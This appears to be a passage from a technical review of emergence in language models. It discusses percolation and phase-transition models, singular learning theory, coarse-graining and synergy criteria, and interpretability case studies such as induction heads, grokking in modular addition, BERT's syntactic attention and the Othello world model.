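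The entry for a stoic lawyer is 0 in $D$ but 1 in the second matrix, which counts three-link routes, because there is one such route, from lawyer to walk to man to stoic. No route of any length leads from telephone to walk.

With enough known pairs, most of a class joins into one giant component, and the network can tell which words belong together. For $E$ entities and $K$ properties, the critical share of known pairs is

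$$p_c \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{EK}}$$

which is about $\sqrt{EK}$ pairs in total. A class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties would need about 400 of its 162,000 possible pairs.

Quadrupling the number of properties would double the number of pairs needed. In the experiments, adding descriptive properties delayed the last improvement but didn't affect the two earlier ones. Lubana and colleagues report that their model predicts the size of the delay. The shape of the curve also fits the model, since percolation is a continuous transition and the score rose from a plateau without a jump. However, the model doesn't explain the much more sudden change at 1,000 steps, which involved different rules. The formula also gives the threshold as a number of pairs, so it can predict how the threshold moves when the language changes, but not the training step at which the network will reach it.

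These results are good evidence that a transformer can improve at several tasks at once because it has learned a shared structure. But they depend on the researchers having written the language themselves. Nobody has a comparable graph of English, so nobody can calculate how much text a language model needs before the concepts behind a real ability percolate.

### Looking for transitions during training

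Some researchers look for transitions without knowing in advance what structure a network will learn. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics about models in which many different parameter values give the same predictions. Take parameter values at a local minimum of the loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby values whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. For small $\epsilon$, and leaving out a logarithmic factor,

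$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the local learning coefficient. If there is one parameter $w$ and the loss is $w^2$, the values with loss up to $\epsilon$ form an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\kappa$ is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and $\kappa$ is 1/4. A lower coefficient means that the minimum is flatter and the solution, in this sense, simpler.

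In Bayesian inference, which weighs all possible parameter values by how well they fit the data, a solution with loss $L$ has a free energy of approximately

$$F_n = nL + \kappa \ln n$$

after $n$ examples, and the solution with the lowest free energy dominates. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a coefficient of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 20. The simple solution wins up to about 9,100 examples, and the complex one wins after that. The probability of a solution is proportional to $e^{-F_n}$, so just 500 examples later the complex solution is almost 90 times as probable as the simple one. This is much like a first-order transition, with the number of examples as the control parameter.

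Developers don't train networks by Bayesian inference, so Hoogland and colleagues used the theory only as an analogy. They estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, and divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient briefly stopped changing. Then they looked for changes in the model's behavior.

| Training steps | What the model learned |
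|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | To predict the next token from the current one alone |
| 900 to 6,500 | To use word order and predict common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | To attend to the previous token, the first part of a mechanism for copying repeated patterns |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | The rest of that mechanism, which improved its use of earlier text |
| After 17,000 | Nothing significant that the researchers could find |

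A second network, trained to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input, also went through five stages. Training with other seeds produced a similar division. Impressively, a purely geometric measure picks out changes that make sense to a human reader. But Hoogland and colleagues haven't shown that the geometry causes the changes, and current theories of network development don't explain why the coefficient fell in some stages. The stages are also long. The second network learned to use its examples between steps 1,000 and 40,000, so this is evidence for stages of development rather than for sharp transitions. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be even more gradual.

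*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold and Schäfer, 2024) adapts a method from physics to measure the statistical distance between the distributions of text a model generates as some parameter varies. An unusually large distance between neighbouring values of the parameter indicates a possible transition. The method works on real language models if their next-token probabilities are available, and it doesn't require choosing an order parameter first. But it shows only where behaviour changes quickly. A new answer format could produce as large a distance as a new ability, and researchers would still have to test whether the change sharpens in larger systems.

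In a November 2025 study, Hong and Hong claim to have found a transition in a very small model. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's plays one character at a time, using five random seeds. At regular points in training they had it generate text, and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the plays. The average length of correct words rose from 1.5 to 2.5 characters, with a sharp increase between about steps 230 and 250. The number of different incorrect words peaked and then collapsed, while the loss showed nothing unusual.

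They also divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and calculated the index of dispersion, $D$, which is the variance of these counts divided by their mean. Events that follow a Poisson distribution have a $D$ of 1, and more evenly spaced events have a lower $D$. $D$ fell from about 1 to well below 1 for correct words and rose for incorrect words. Hong and Hong interpret this as a reorganisation of how the model builds words. They regard the temporary increase in errors as a sign of a first-order transition, in which a system must cross a barrier between two states.

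The dispersion result is weaker than it looks, because each window contains a fixed number of words. If each word is correct with probability $q$, independently of the others, the count of correct words has mean $21q$ and variance $21q(1-q)$. Then

$$D_{\text{correct}} = 1-q, \qquad D_{\text{incorrect}} = q$$

As $q$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, $D$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect ones. Hong and Hong report this pattern, but it would appear even if accuracy improved slowly and nothing reorganised. Their other measure, the distance of the counts from a Poisson distribution, changes with $q$ for the same reason. The change in word length is separate evidence that the model began to form longer words fairly quickly. But Hong and Hong trained only one size of model and left testing whether the change sharpens with model size to future work, so they haven't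 shown that it was a phase transition.

### Emergence as a limit

Two works from 2026 define emergence using a limit of infinite size. In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) write $\mathcal{E}(N,P,K)$ for the performance of a model with $P$ parameters after $K$ training steps on $N$ data points. They say the model displays emergent intelligence if its performance approaches a limit as all three quantities grow without bound. They call this limit the emergent performance, and a scaling law describes how fast real models approach it.

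To find out when the limit exists, Shu and colleagues treat a network as a stack of blocks and let the stack become infinitely deep. The number Lip($T$) measures whether applying the block $T$ over and over brings different inputs closer together or drives them apart. For example, Lip($T$) is 1/2 if every block halves its input, in which case an infinite stack shrinks every input to zero, and 2 if every block doubles its input, in which case the outputs grow forever. They conclude that emergence occurs only at the boundary, where Lip($T$) is 1, and that models with GPT-2's block design have a limit but models with GPT-1's design do not.

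This may be useful for designing networks that remain stable as they get deeper, and Shu and colleagues report experiments on existing open models that support one of their conditions. But it is too easy to satisfy as a definition of emergence. A stack of blocks that pass on their input unchanged also has a Lip($T$) of 1 and an obvious limit, even though the extra blocks do nothing. The definition also doesn't require smaller models to lack anything. GPT-3 has nearly the same design as GPT-2, so the theory classifies the whole family the same way and can't distinguish the family's sudden improvement at addition from its steady improvement at trivia.

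*From Approximation to Emergence* stays closer to physics. It starts with a sequence of models $M_s$, where $s$ can stand for scale, training time or another such quantity. $\mathcal{D}_\lambda$ is the distribution of test problems under a task condition $\lambda$, and $m$ is a scoring rule. The ability observable is

$$A_s(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_\lambda}\big[m(M_s,x,y)\big]$$

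which is the average score, between 0 and 1, of model $M_s$ on problems of that kind. It is an emergence candidate if every $A_s(\lambda)$ is a smooth function of $\lambda$, but

$$A_s(\lambda) \to A_\infty(\lambda), \quad \text{where } A_\infty \text{ changes sharply near some } \lambda_c$$

For an invented example, let $\lambda$ run from 0 for the hardest problems to 1 for the easiest, and let the score be $1/(1+e^{-s(\lambda-0.5)})$.

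| Scale $s$ | Score at $\lambda = 0.45$ | Score at $\lambda = 0.55$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 62% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

Every curve is smooth, but the curves approach a step at 0.5. The definition thus separates the size of the system, $s$, from the control parameter, $\lambda$, which a plot of scores against model size cannot do. It also allows the test for sharpening. Near a critical point, one expects

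$$A_s(\lambda) \approx F\big((\lambda-\lambda_c)\,s^{1/\nu}\big)$$

so that the width of the transition shrinks as $s^{-1/\nu}$, and curves for all sizes coincide when plotted against the quantity in the outer brackets. In the example $\nu$ is 1. The $n^{-1/3}$ rounding of a random graph corresponds to a $\nu$ of 3.

A third definition in the book concerns how quickly finite models approach the limit. The gap in a model's ability is $\epsilon_{\text{gen}}(N,P,\partial\ell)$, where $\partial\ell$ measures how far training stopped short of the best possible loss. Studying emergence then involves both the ideal value, $\epsilon_{\text{gen}}(\infty,\infty,0)$, and the speed at which models approach it. As in Shu and colleagues' theory, the difference from the ideal has three parts, due to imperfect training, limited size and limited data. A finite model has the ability if these errors add up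 to less than the margin by which the ideal model exceeds a required score. If the ideal model scores 90% and the requirement is 70%, the errors must total less than 20 points. This definition again relies on a cut-off, which Wei and colleagues left unspecified, and errors that shrink smoothly will cross any cut-off at some point.

The book does not prove that any existing language model meets its definition of an emergence candidate. Its closest example is a simplified attention network that learns linear regression from examples in its input. Theorists can calculate the network's behaviour in the limit where the number of examples and the variety of training tasks grow in proportion to the dimension of the problem, and the amount of training data grows with the square of the dimension. The network memorises the training tasks until they are varied enough for it to solve new ones. The book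 proposes, as a research project, proving that such a transition occurs in more realistic networks and checking for the same exponent in small transformers.

To apply the definition to GPT-3's addition, one could let $\lambda$ be the number of digits and plot a curve for each model size. For a phase transition, the curves would have to become steeper around a fixed number of digits as model size increased. The published scores suggest that the number of digits at which models fail rises with model size instead. The 6.7-billion-parameter model failed at three digits, while the largest model solved 80% of three-digit problems but only 9 to 10% of five-digit ones. This does not rule out a phase transition, because the total number of links needed for a giant component also grows with the size of the graph. That threshold is fixed only when measured in links per node, and it is unclear what the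 corresponding measure would be for the length of a sum.

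## Can emergence be defined by what changes inside the network?

GPT-3's addition scores don't show whether it adds by a general method or draws on a huge number of separate cases. Krakauer and colleagues consider this difference more important than the shape of the scaling curve. They want to reserve "emergence" for good performance that comes from a new and simpler organisation inside the network. To show that an ability emerged, researchers would at least have to identify a few internal variables that explain or predict the behaviour without reference to individual weights and activations. A sudden or surprising rise in scores would be neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence.

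### Ignoring the molecules

Their main example is fluid dynamics. A glass of water contains nearly 10²⁵ molecules, and a molecular description has to give the position and momentum of each one. Fluid dynamics uses a few bulk properties instead, such as mass and pressure. Replacing many detailed variables with a few summary variables is called coarse-graining, and a theory that makes predictions from the summary variables alone is an effective theory.

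A good summary screens off the details, which means that the details add nothing to the prediction once one knows the summary. If $V$ is the summary, $A$ the details and $Y$ the thing to predict, then

$$P(Y \mid V, A) = P(Y \mid V)$$

The column method of addition is a small example. To add 347 and 285, one first adds 7 and 5, writes down 2 and carries 1. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 45 produce a carry, and the pair affects the tens column only through the carry. A network that represented the carry internally would have coarse-grained the problem, while one that had stored the answers to all one million sums of two numbers below 1,000 would not have. Both networks would score 100% on OpenAI's test.

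Krakauer and colleagues require emergence to involve a shortcut to a network's answers, whereas Bedau's criterion says such a shortcut rules out weak emergence. They quote Anthropic researchers who found that a faithful description of a model's mechanisms seems to need an "overwhelmingly large causal graph", and they count this against emergence. Havlík sees such complexity as the source of emergence.

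### Five conditions, and how many are enough

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions for emergence. The last column of the table says what evidence each would require in a language model.

| Condition | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more components of the same kind produces a new organisation with a simpler description | A mechanism that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that is simple to describe |
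| Criticality | A rapid change produces an organisation that needs a new description | An internal quantity that changes at the same point as the scores |
| Compression | The model forms compressed representations and uses them to work better | A small set of internal variables, and proof that the model relies on them |
| Novel bases | The model finds a small "alphabet" for encoding regularities | A few components whose combinations account for many different activations |
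| Generalisation | What the model learned for one task helps with different ones | Success on problems unlike those in the training data |

An unusual curve is not enough to meet any of these definitions. In double descent, for example, a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. Some researchers have proposed this as a case of emergence, but Krakauer and colleagues reject it because ordinary linear regression can produce the same curve.

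The paper is not consistent about how many of its five conditions must hold. Its list says that the term typically applies when "at least some" do, while its conclusion requires "one or more". If one were enough, a model could qualify by generalisation alone, which testers could establish without looking inside the network. But the paper also calls a coarse-graining that still predicts the system a "minimum and necessary signature" of emergence. The most consistent reading is that emergence always requires such a coarse-graining and that the five conditions are different ways of reaching or recognising one. This reading doesn't settle whether a model that compresses its data well but fails to generalise shows emergence.

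### Structure from parts and structure from data

Krakauer and colleagues apply a stricter standard for emergence to trained systems than to physical ones. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed, which is a collective property of its silicon and oxygen atoms. The researchers call this kind of emergence "knowledge-out", because complex behaviour comes out of simple parts that follow simple rules. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which absorb much of their structure from a complicated environment.

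If a large collection of identical molecules starts to behave in a new way, the cause is probably a change in how they are organised. Training, however, adjusts every parameter of a language model separately, using text that is already highly structured, so the model may have copied that structure piece by piece. Its scores could jump without any reorganisation, since a computer program may do nothing useful until the last missing part is in place. Krakauer and colleagues therefore want evidence of both the local mechanism and the global property. Flocks of birds meet this standard. The local mechanism is that each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to the group, and the global property is that the whole flock avoids obstacles.

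Engineered devices complicate the proposal. A pocket calculator also computes a carry, which screens off the details of its transistors. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that all engineered systems need this kind of screening off, but say that people rarely call them emergent, since somebody designed them to behave as they do. Whether a property counts as emergent then depends on the system's history as well as its internal organisation, which brings back the ambiguity of "trained for". Krakauer and colleagues say that one would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it, but they do not explain how to tell when that has happened.

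They also separate emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, which uses coarse-grained concepts to solve a broad range of problems efficiently, often by analogy. For example, physicists reuse the inverse square law for gravity, electrostatics and sound. Under this distinction, a calculator is capable but not intelligent, and the same would be true of a language model that surpassed every human by brute force. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), a response to their paper, credits this emphasis on compression, reuse and analogy with giving a clear way to measure progress.

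### Three questions about a circuit

Berti and colleagues turn the proposal into a test by asking whether a low-dimensional circuit (a part of the network that a few variables can describe) tracks the ability, whether intervening on the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit screens off the weights.

Suppose researchers suspect that a network uses a carry when it adds. They first look for a pattern of activations that is present when the final digits add to ten or more. This pattern could be a side effect, so they suppress it while the network adds 347 and 285. If the network relies on it, the answer should change from 632 to 622. Finally, they check whether the rest of the network's activity helps predict its answers. If the network has memorised some common sums, such as 125 + 125, suppressing the carry will not change its answers to those. The carry would then pass the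 first two tests but only partly pass the third.

Screening off is the hardest of the three to establish. All the activations together determine the network's output, so a few variables screen them off completely only if those variables determine the output too. In real circuits, they will usually do so only approximately. Neither Krakauer and colleagues nor Berti and colleagues say how close the approximation must be, which leaves the same problem of choosing a cut-off that arises with test scores.

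The requirement can also be too easy to meet. Once we know the network's final scores for each possible next token, nothing it computed earlier helps predict its output, but the scores don't explain how the network adds. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) notes a similar problem with related criteria, some of which can be met by merging all of a system's states into one. To be informative, the variables have to be few, appear before the answer, and distinguish the cases we want to explain.

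Berti and colleagues say that most of the 137 abilities in the 2022 paper have not been tested against this standard. They don't reject those abilities, and they still use the 2022 definition to select the literature for their survey. They use the three questions to judge how convincing a claim of emergence is.

### Measuring emergence between levels

Some researchers have tried to express the advantage of a higher-level description as a number. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues introduced a measure called causal emergence in 2013. As Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, it applies to a system with $N$ states in which $T_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. The effective information is

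$$EI = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{N\,T_{ij}}{\sum_k T_{kj}}\right), \qquad CE = EI_{\text{macro}} - EI_{\text{micro}}$$

Effective information, $EI$, measures how many bits one learns about the next state by putting the system into a state chosen uniformly at random. Causal emergence, $CE$, is positive if the coarse-grained system has more effective information than the detailed one.

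Yuan and colleagues give an example with four states. If the system is in one of the first three, it moves to any of those three with equal probability. If it is in the fourth, it stays there. Merging the first three states produces a system with two states, each of which always leads back to itself, so no randomness remains. The detailed system has an $EI$ of 0.81 bits and the merged one has 1 bit, so $CE$ is 0.19. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, shows that the gap grows with the size of the random group. With 99 states in the group instead of three, the detailed system's $EI$ falls to 0.08 bits, while the merged system still has 1 bit.

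In this example, merging states adds information only because it changes how often each state gets chosen. The random group receives three quarters of the choices in the detailed system but only half in the merged one. If the group receives half in both, both systems have exactly 1 bit. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) reports a similar criticism from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that the advantage disappears when states are weighted by how often they actually occur. The paper responds that many other measures of causation still show an advantage under that weighting. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) acknowledges the criticism of equal weighting and bases a new version of causal emergence on how sufficient and how necessary causes are for their effects, though its calculations still weight all states equally.

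Applying the formula to a language model is impractical. A network of only 100 on-off neurons would have about 10³⁰ states, and the formula requires the transition probabilities between all of them. Real activations are also continuous. Yuan and colleagues describe an extension to neural networks in which $EI$ rose with the number of dimensions. This was unreasonable, so the extension's developers divided $EI$ by that number. A positive value would also not show that the network can do anything useful, because the formula doesn't measure performance on tasks.

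Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a different criterion. They call a system's behaviour emergent only if the parts together carry information about the outcome that no part carries alone, which they call synergy. "Exclusive or" is the standard case, since neither input alone says anything about the output. One of their tests compares how well a summary variable $V$ predicts its own future with how well the individual parts $X_k$ predict it:

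$$\Psi = I(V_t; V_{t+\ell}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+\ell})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable gives about another, and $\ell$ is the time between the two measurements. Suppose three switches change at random, except that the number of "on" switches stays odd if it starts odd and even if it starts even. If $V$ records whether that number is odd, its current value predicts its later value perfectly and no single switch helps predict it, so $\Psi$ is 1 bit. If the three switches instead share one setting, chosen at random and then kept, each switch predicts $V$ perfectly and $\Psi$ is 1 − 3 = −2 bits.

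The second case shows how this criterion can conflict with that of Krakauer and colleagues. If a network stored its carry in many neurons at once, the carry could still screen off the details, but $\Psi$ might well be negative. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that such duplication lowers $\Psi$ and that a negative value doesn't rule out synergy. They also point out that the theory leaves open whether a language model's parts are its neurons, attention heads or layers.

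Synergy can at least be measured in real models. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, recorded attention heads while models wrote 100-token answers, then calculated the synergy between every pair of heads. Synergy was concentrated in the middle layers. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, this pattern was absent at the start of training and formed gradually. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced scores on mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads. This is good evidence that training creates an organisation that performance depends on. But the method reduces each head's output to one number per token, and the study doesn't connect the pattern to the appearance of any particular ability.

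Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, measured how much information passes from one layer to the next for a whole sequence, and subtracted the average for single tokens. On arithmetic tasks, their measure rose steeply over roughly the same range of model sizes as the scores. They stress that this is a different notion from emergent abilities. The measure needs about 300,000 samples of equal length, and its estimates look unreliable. The reported value for lists of six items drawn from at most 25 is 82 bits, but there are no more than about 128 million such lists, so the layers can share at most 27 bits about them.

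### Is this still about abilities?

Krakauer and colleagues could be accused of changing the subject, since Wei and colleagues asked what larger models can do, and an answer about internal variables doesn't address that. Krakauer and colleagues' best reply is that a model's internal mechanism affects what it will be able to do next. For example, a table of sums is useless for numbers it doesn't contain, while column addition works for numbers of any length. This reply justifies studying mechanisms, but it doesn't show that Wei and colleagues were wrong to define emergence by what models can do. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a jump in behaviour as a candidate for emergence, and treats whether a new mechanism formed as a separate question.

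The proposal could also exclude important abilities. A model that finds software vulnerabilities with millions of unrelated rules of thumb might not count as having an emergent ability, but it would be just as useful to an attacker as one with an elegant method. Krakauer and colleagues can accept this, because they don't equate "not emergent" with "unimportant", and they expect many capabilities of language models to exceed those of humans, as those of calculators already do. Their definition is therefore a poor guide to which abilities a safety team should watch, and a team that adopted it would need a separate term for new and dangerous abilities.

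A more practical problem is that the definition depends on interpretability tools, which researchers use to work out what happens inside a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of that field, says that it "remains an open question" which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms. Outsiders also can't examine the weights of most commercial models. An ability might seem to become emergent merely because someone invented a better tool, much as it could stop being unpredictable because someone invented a better forecasting method.

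The two cases differ, however, because a successful forecast makes an ability predictable to the forecaster, whereas a better tool would reveal a carry that the network was already using. Until someone looks, the right verdict is "unknown" rather than "not emergent". This reply works well for a clear case like the carry, but less well for a circuit that predicts, say, 80% of a model's answers, because better tools can't settle how much of the behaviour a few variables must explain for the ability to count as emergent.

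## Has such internal change been found in language models?

Researchers have found several such changes, mostly in small models or in networks trained on artificial tasks. In the best cases, they identified an internal structure, tested whether the model depends on it, and checked whether an ability appeared as the structure formed. Nearly all of these studies followed models through training instead of comparing finished models of different sizes.

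### Induction heads

The sudden improvement in in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues observed has a known mechanism, at least in small models. Two attention heads in different layers work together to copy repeated patterns. Suppose a model has read these four tokens and has to predict the fifth:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Mrs | Dursley | smiled | Mrs |
| Record added by the first head | | after "Mrs" | after "Dursley" | after "smiled" |

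In an early layer, the first head adds to each position a record of the token before it. In a later layer, the second head, called an induction head, attends from the current token, "Mrs", to the position with the record 'after "Mrs"'. That position, position 2, holds "Dursley", so the head raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. One layer isn't enough, because a head can compare only what two positions already contain, and position 2 contains nothing about the token before it until a head in an earlier layer adds that record.

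The rule works for any pair of tokens. Olsson and colleagues therefore identified induction heads by giving models a sequence of random tokens twice, so that the models could not rely on memorised phrases.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" analysed 34 models. In those with more than one layer, the benefit from earlier text rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 (in units of loss) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same period. The change left a visible bump in the loss curve. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, one model became much better at predicting a repeated name. It also became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", as a copying mechanism should, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

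Two interventions support the explanation. The first changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the job. Each position has a key, a list of numbers that heads use to decide where to attend. Olsson and colleagues blended the key $k_j$ at position $j$ with the one before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

where training sets $\alpha$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. One-layer models then developed the in-context learning that they otherwise lacked, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. The second intervention removed individual heads from trained models. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning turned out to depend on induction heads.

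The evidence is weaker for larger models. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so they could show only that induction heads and in-context learning appeared together. Other combinations of heads may form at the same time and contribute to in-context learning. Some induction heads in the largest model helped to translate between languages or match abstract patterns, which suggests that the mechanism does more than literal copying. But this doesn't show that induction heads explain how GPT-3 learned to add from examples in its prompt.

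*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a minimal model with 19 numbers and tracks them through training. Three became large, and together they formed an induction head. When the researchers let only these three change, the induction head developed in much the same way and slightly faster. This three-variable description comes close to the effective theory that Krakauer and colleagues ask for, although only for a very simple network.

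### Gradual progress behind a sudden score

An internal change can also be gradual when the score changes suddenly. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where sums wrap around to 0 at 113, so 100 + 30 gives 17. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right, but it failed on most of the remaining pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement on pairs outside the training data is called grokking.

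Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method from its parameters. It turns each number into several angles, adds the angles, and gives every possible answer $c$ a score of approximately

$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add and $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each wave. At the right answer, $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113, so all five cosines equal 1. At wrong answers, the waves partly cancel. If the weights were all 1, then for 100 + 30 the answer 17 would score 5 and the answer 18 would score about −2.

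These five waves account for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. The network has 512 neurons in its middle layer, but only ten combinations of their activations matter, two for each wave. When Nanda and colleagues removed those ten, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from random guessing. When they kept only those ten, the loss fell to half its original value. This is some of the strongest evidence that a handful of variables can screen off the rest of a network.

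The researchers then used this knowledge to define two measures of hidden progress. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five waves contribute to its output. Excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when everything except the five waves contributes. The researchers used both measures to divide training into three phases.

| Passes through the data | What happened |
|---|---|
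| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised the training pairs without using the five waves |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The waves gradually took over, while the loss on new pairs stayed flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The network lost its memorised answers, and the loss on new pairs suddenly dropped |

The sudden improvement therefore came after the general method had formed. It happened as weight decay, a part of training that steadily pushes parameters towards zero, removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never learned to handle new pairs. With enough training data, it learned to handle new pairs at the same time as it learned the practice pairs.

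Nanda and colleagues could calculate their two measures only because they knew which five waves the finished network would use. They say they cannot predict when the score will jump. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led networks to qualitatively different methods of modular addition. The method in one small network is therefore weak evidence about how another adds, and weaker still about how a language model that learned arithmetic from general text does.

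### Grammar in a masked language model

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, an older type of language model trained on real text to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "The dog that chased the cats barks", such a head might attend from "barks" to its subject, "dog", rather than to the nearer "cats". Chen and colleagues measured this structure by checking how well the heads' attention matched the grammatical analysis of newspaper articles. They measured ability with BLiMP, a test in which the model has to prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Guessing would score 50%.

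The loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. The grammatical attention structure appeared abruptly at the start of the drop, and scores on BLiMP began to rise sharply soon afterwards. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with three random seeds and when they switched to continuous metrics.

The structure might still have been a by-product of training. To find out, they added a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. These are the averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps:

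| Attention between related words | Loss | Score on BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

A finished network may fail without a structure merely because the rest of the network has adapted to it, so removing a head after training cannot show whether the structure was needed for learning. Chen and colleagues intervened during training to test whether a network could learn grammar without ever developing the structure.

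They conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability. Their results support a weaker claim, that the structure probably helps a model learn grammar quickly but the model can learn a good deal of grammar in other ways. Penalising the structure lowered the model's grammar score by seven points and prevented the sharp rise, yet the model still scored well above chance. Rewarding it did not improve grammar. Among normally trained models with different seeds, those with more of the structure were no better at language tasks. The penalty also discourages attention between related words for any purpose, so part of the damage may be unrelated to grammar.

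Krakauer and colleagues consider this kind of result a candidate for genuine emergence, because a new internal structure appears together with a drop in loss and seems to allow a simpler description. The timing of the compression complicates that reading. Chen and colleagues found that their measures of the model's complexity fell just before the structure appeared, as one would expect from compression. But complexity then rose as the model absorbed more information, until grammatical ability also began to improve sharply.

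### Copying attention patterns into an earlier model

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* tests whether a newly formed structure is enough to produce an ability. Baherwani and colleagues looked inside their Pythia models, the largest of which had 410 million parameters, as the models learned four simple tasks:

- Copying: repeat a string of numbers, including its last number.
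- In-context repetition: complete a word that appeared earlier, such as predicting "tion" after "atten".
- Pattern completion: continue a numbered list.
- Indirect object identification: complete a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

Because each ability appeared abruptly, the researchers could compare the first saved version of a model that answered correctly with the one saved just before it. On the copying task, some heads that had attended almost evenly to all tokens now attended to the previous token or to the token that the model should copy. On the sentence about Mary and John, one head had shifted most of its attention from "John" to "Mary".

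To test whether these changes mattered, the researchers ran the earlier version on the same prompt but forced a head to use the later version's attention pattern. The pattern determines only which tokens a head takes information from, so the earlier version's parameters still determined what the head did with that information. The researchers tried each head separately, picked the 16 that most raised the probability of the right answer, and then changed the patterns of those heads together. This recovered most of the later version's performance. The earlier version could evidently do the rest of the task already, and lacked mainly the ability to attend to the right tokens. Changing fewer heads helped less, so the effect depended on several of them.

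This result makes the abruptness easier to understand, but Baherwani and colleagues used only one prompt for each task, because the same model could acquire the ability at different times for different prompts. They also chose the 16 heads by their effect on that prompt. The method can therefore show that a set of attention patterns is enough to produce one answer, but not that the model has a single general mechanism for the task.

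A further check compared the 16 most important heads for different copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models. The overlap (heads in common divided by all heads on either list) averaged 0.23, compared with 0.05 for randomly chosen heads, but was only 0.07 in one run. Most runs seem to have reused part of a common mechanism across prompts, but a large part of the mechanism varied with the prompt.

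To learn why such patterns take so long to form, the researchers trained small transformers on artificial tasks where they knew the right pattern. In one task, the input was a row of 16 bits, and each output bit depended on whether an odd number of three particular input bits were 1. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then fell in steps. During one of these drops, two heads learned which input bits mattered for one of the outputs. Longer inputs made the task harder. When the researchers biased the heads towards the right pattern, the long flat periods disappeared. On one version of the task with eight relevant bits, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps without this bias, but succeeded completely in under 1,000 with it.

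Networks with more heads also learned faster, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. That could explain why larger Pythia models acquired abilities earlier and more reliably, and it would connect changes during training with differences between model sizes. But MLP-Mixer, a different architecture, learned the bit task about ten times as fast as a transformer, so when an ability appears also depends on the architecture. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that their Pythia tasks are elementary and that they tested no model with a billion parameters or more. Their artificial tasks also use fixed positions, whereas an induction head attends to positions that depend on the content of the text.

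### A board inside an Othello model

Another well-known case comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), though it doesn't involve an ability that appears with scale or during training. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer GPT-style model on 20 million random games of Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "D3" and "E3", with no board or rules. After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained model.

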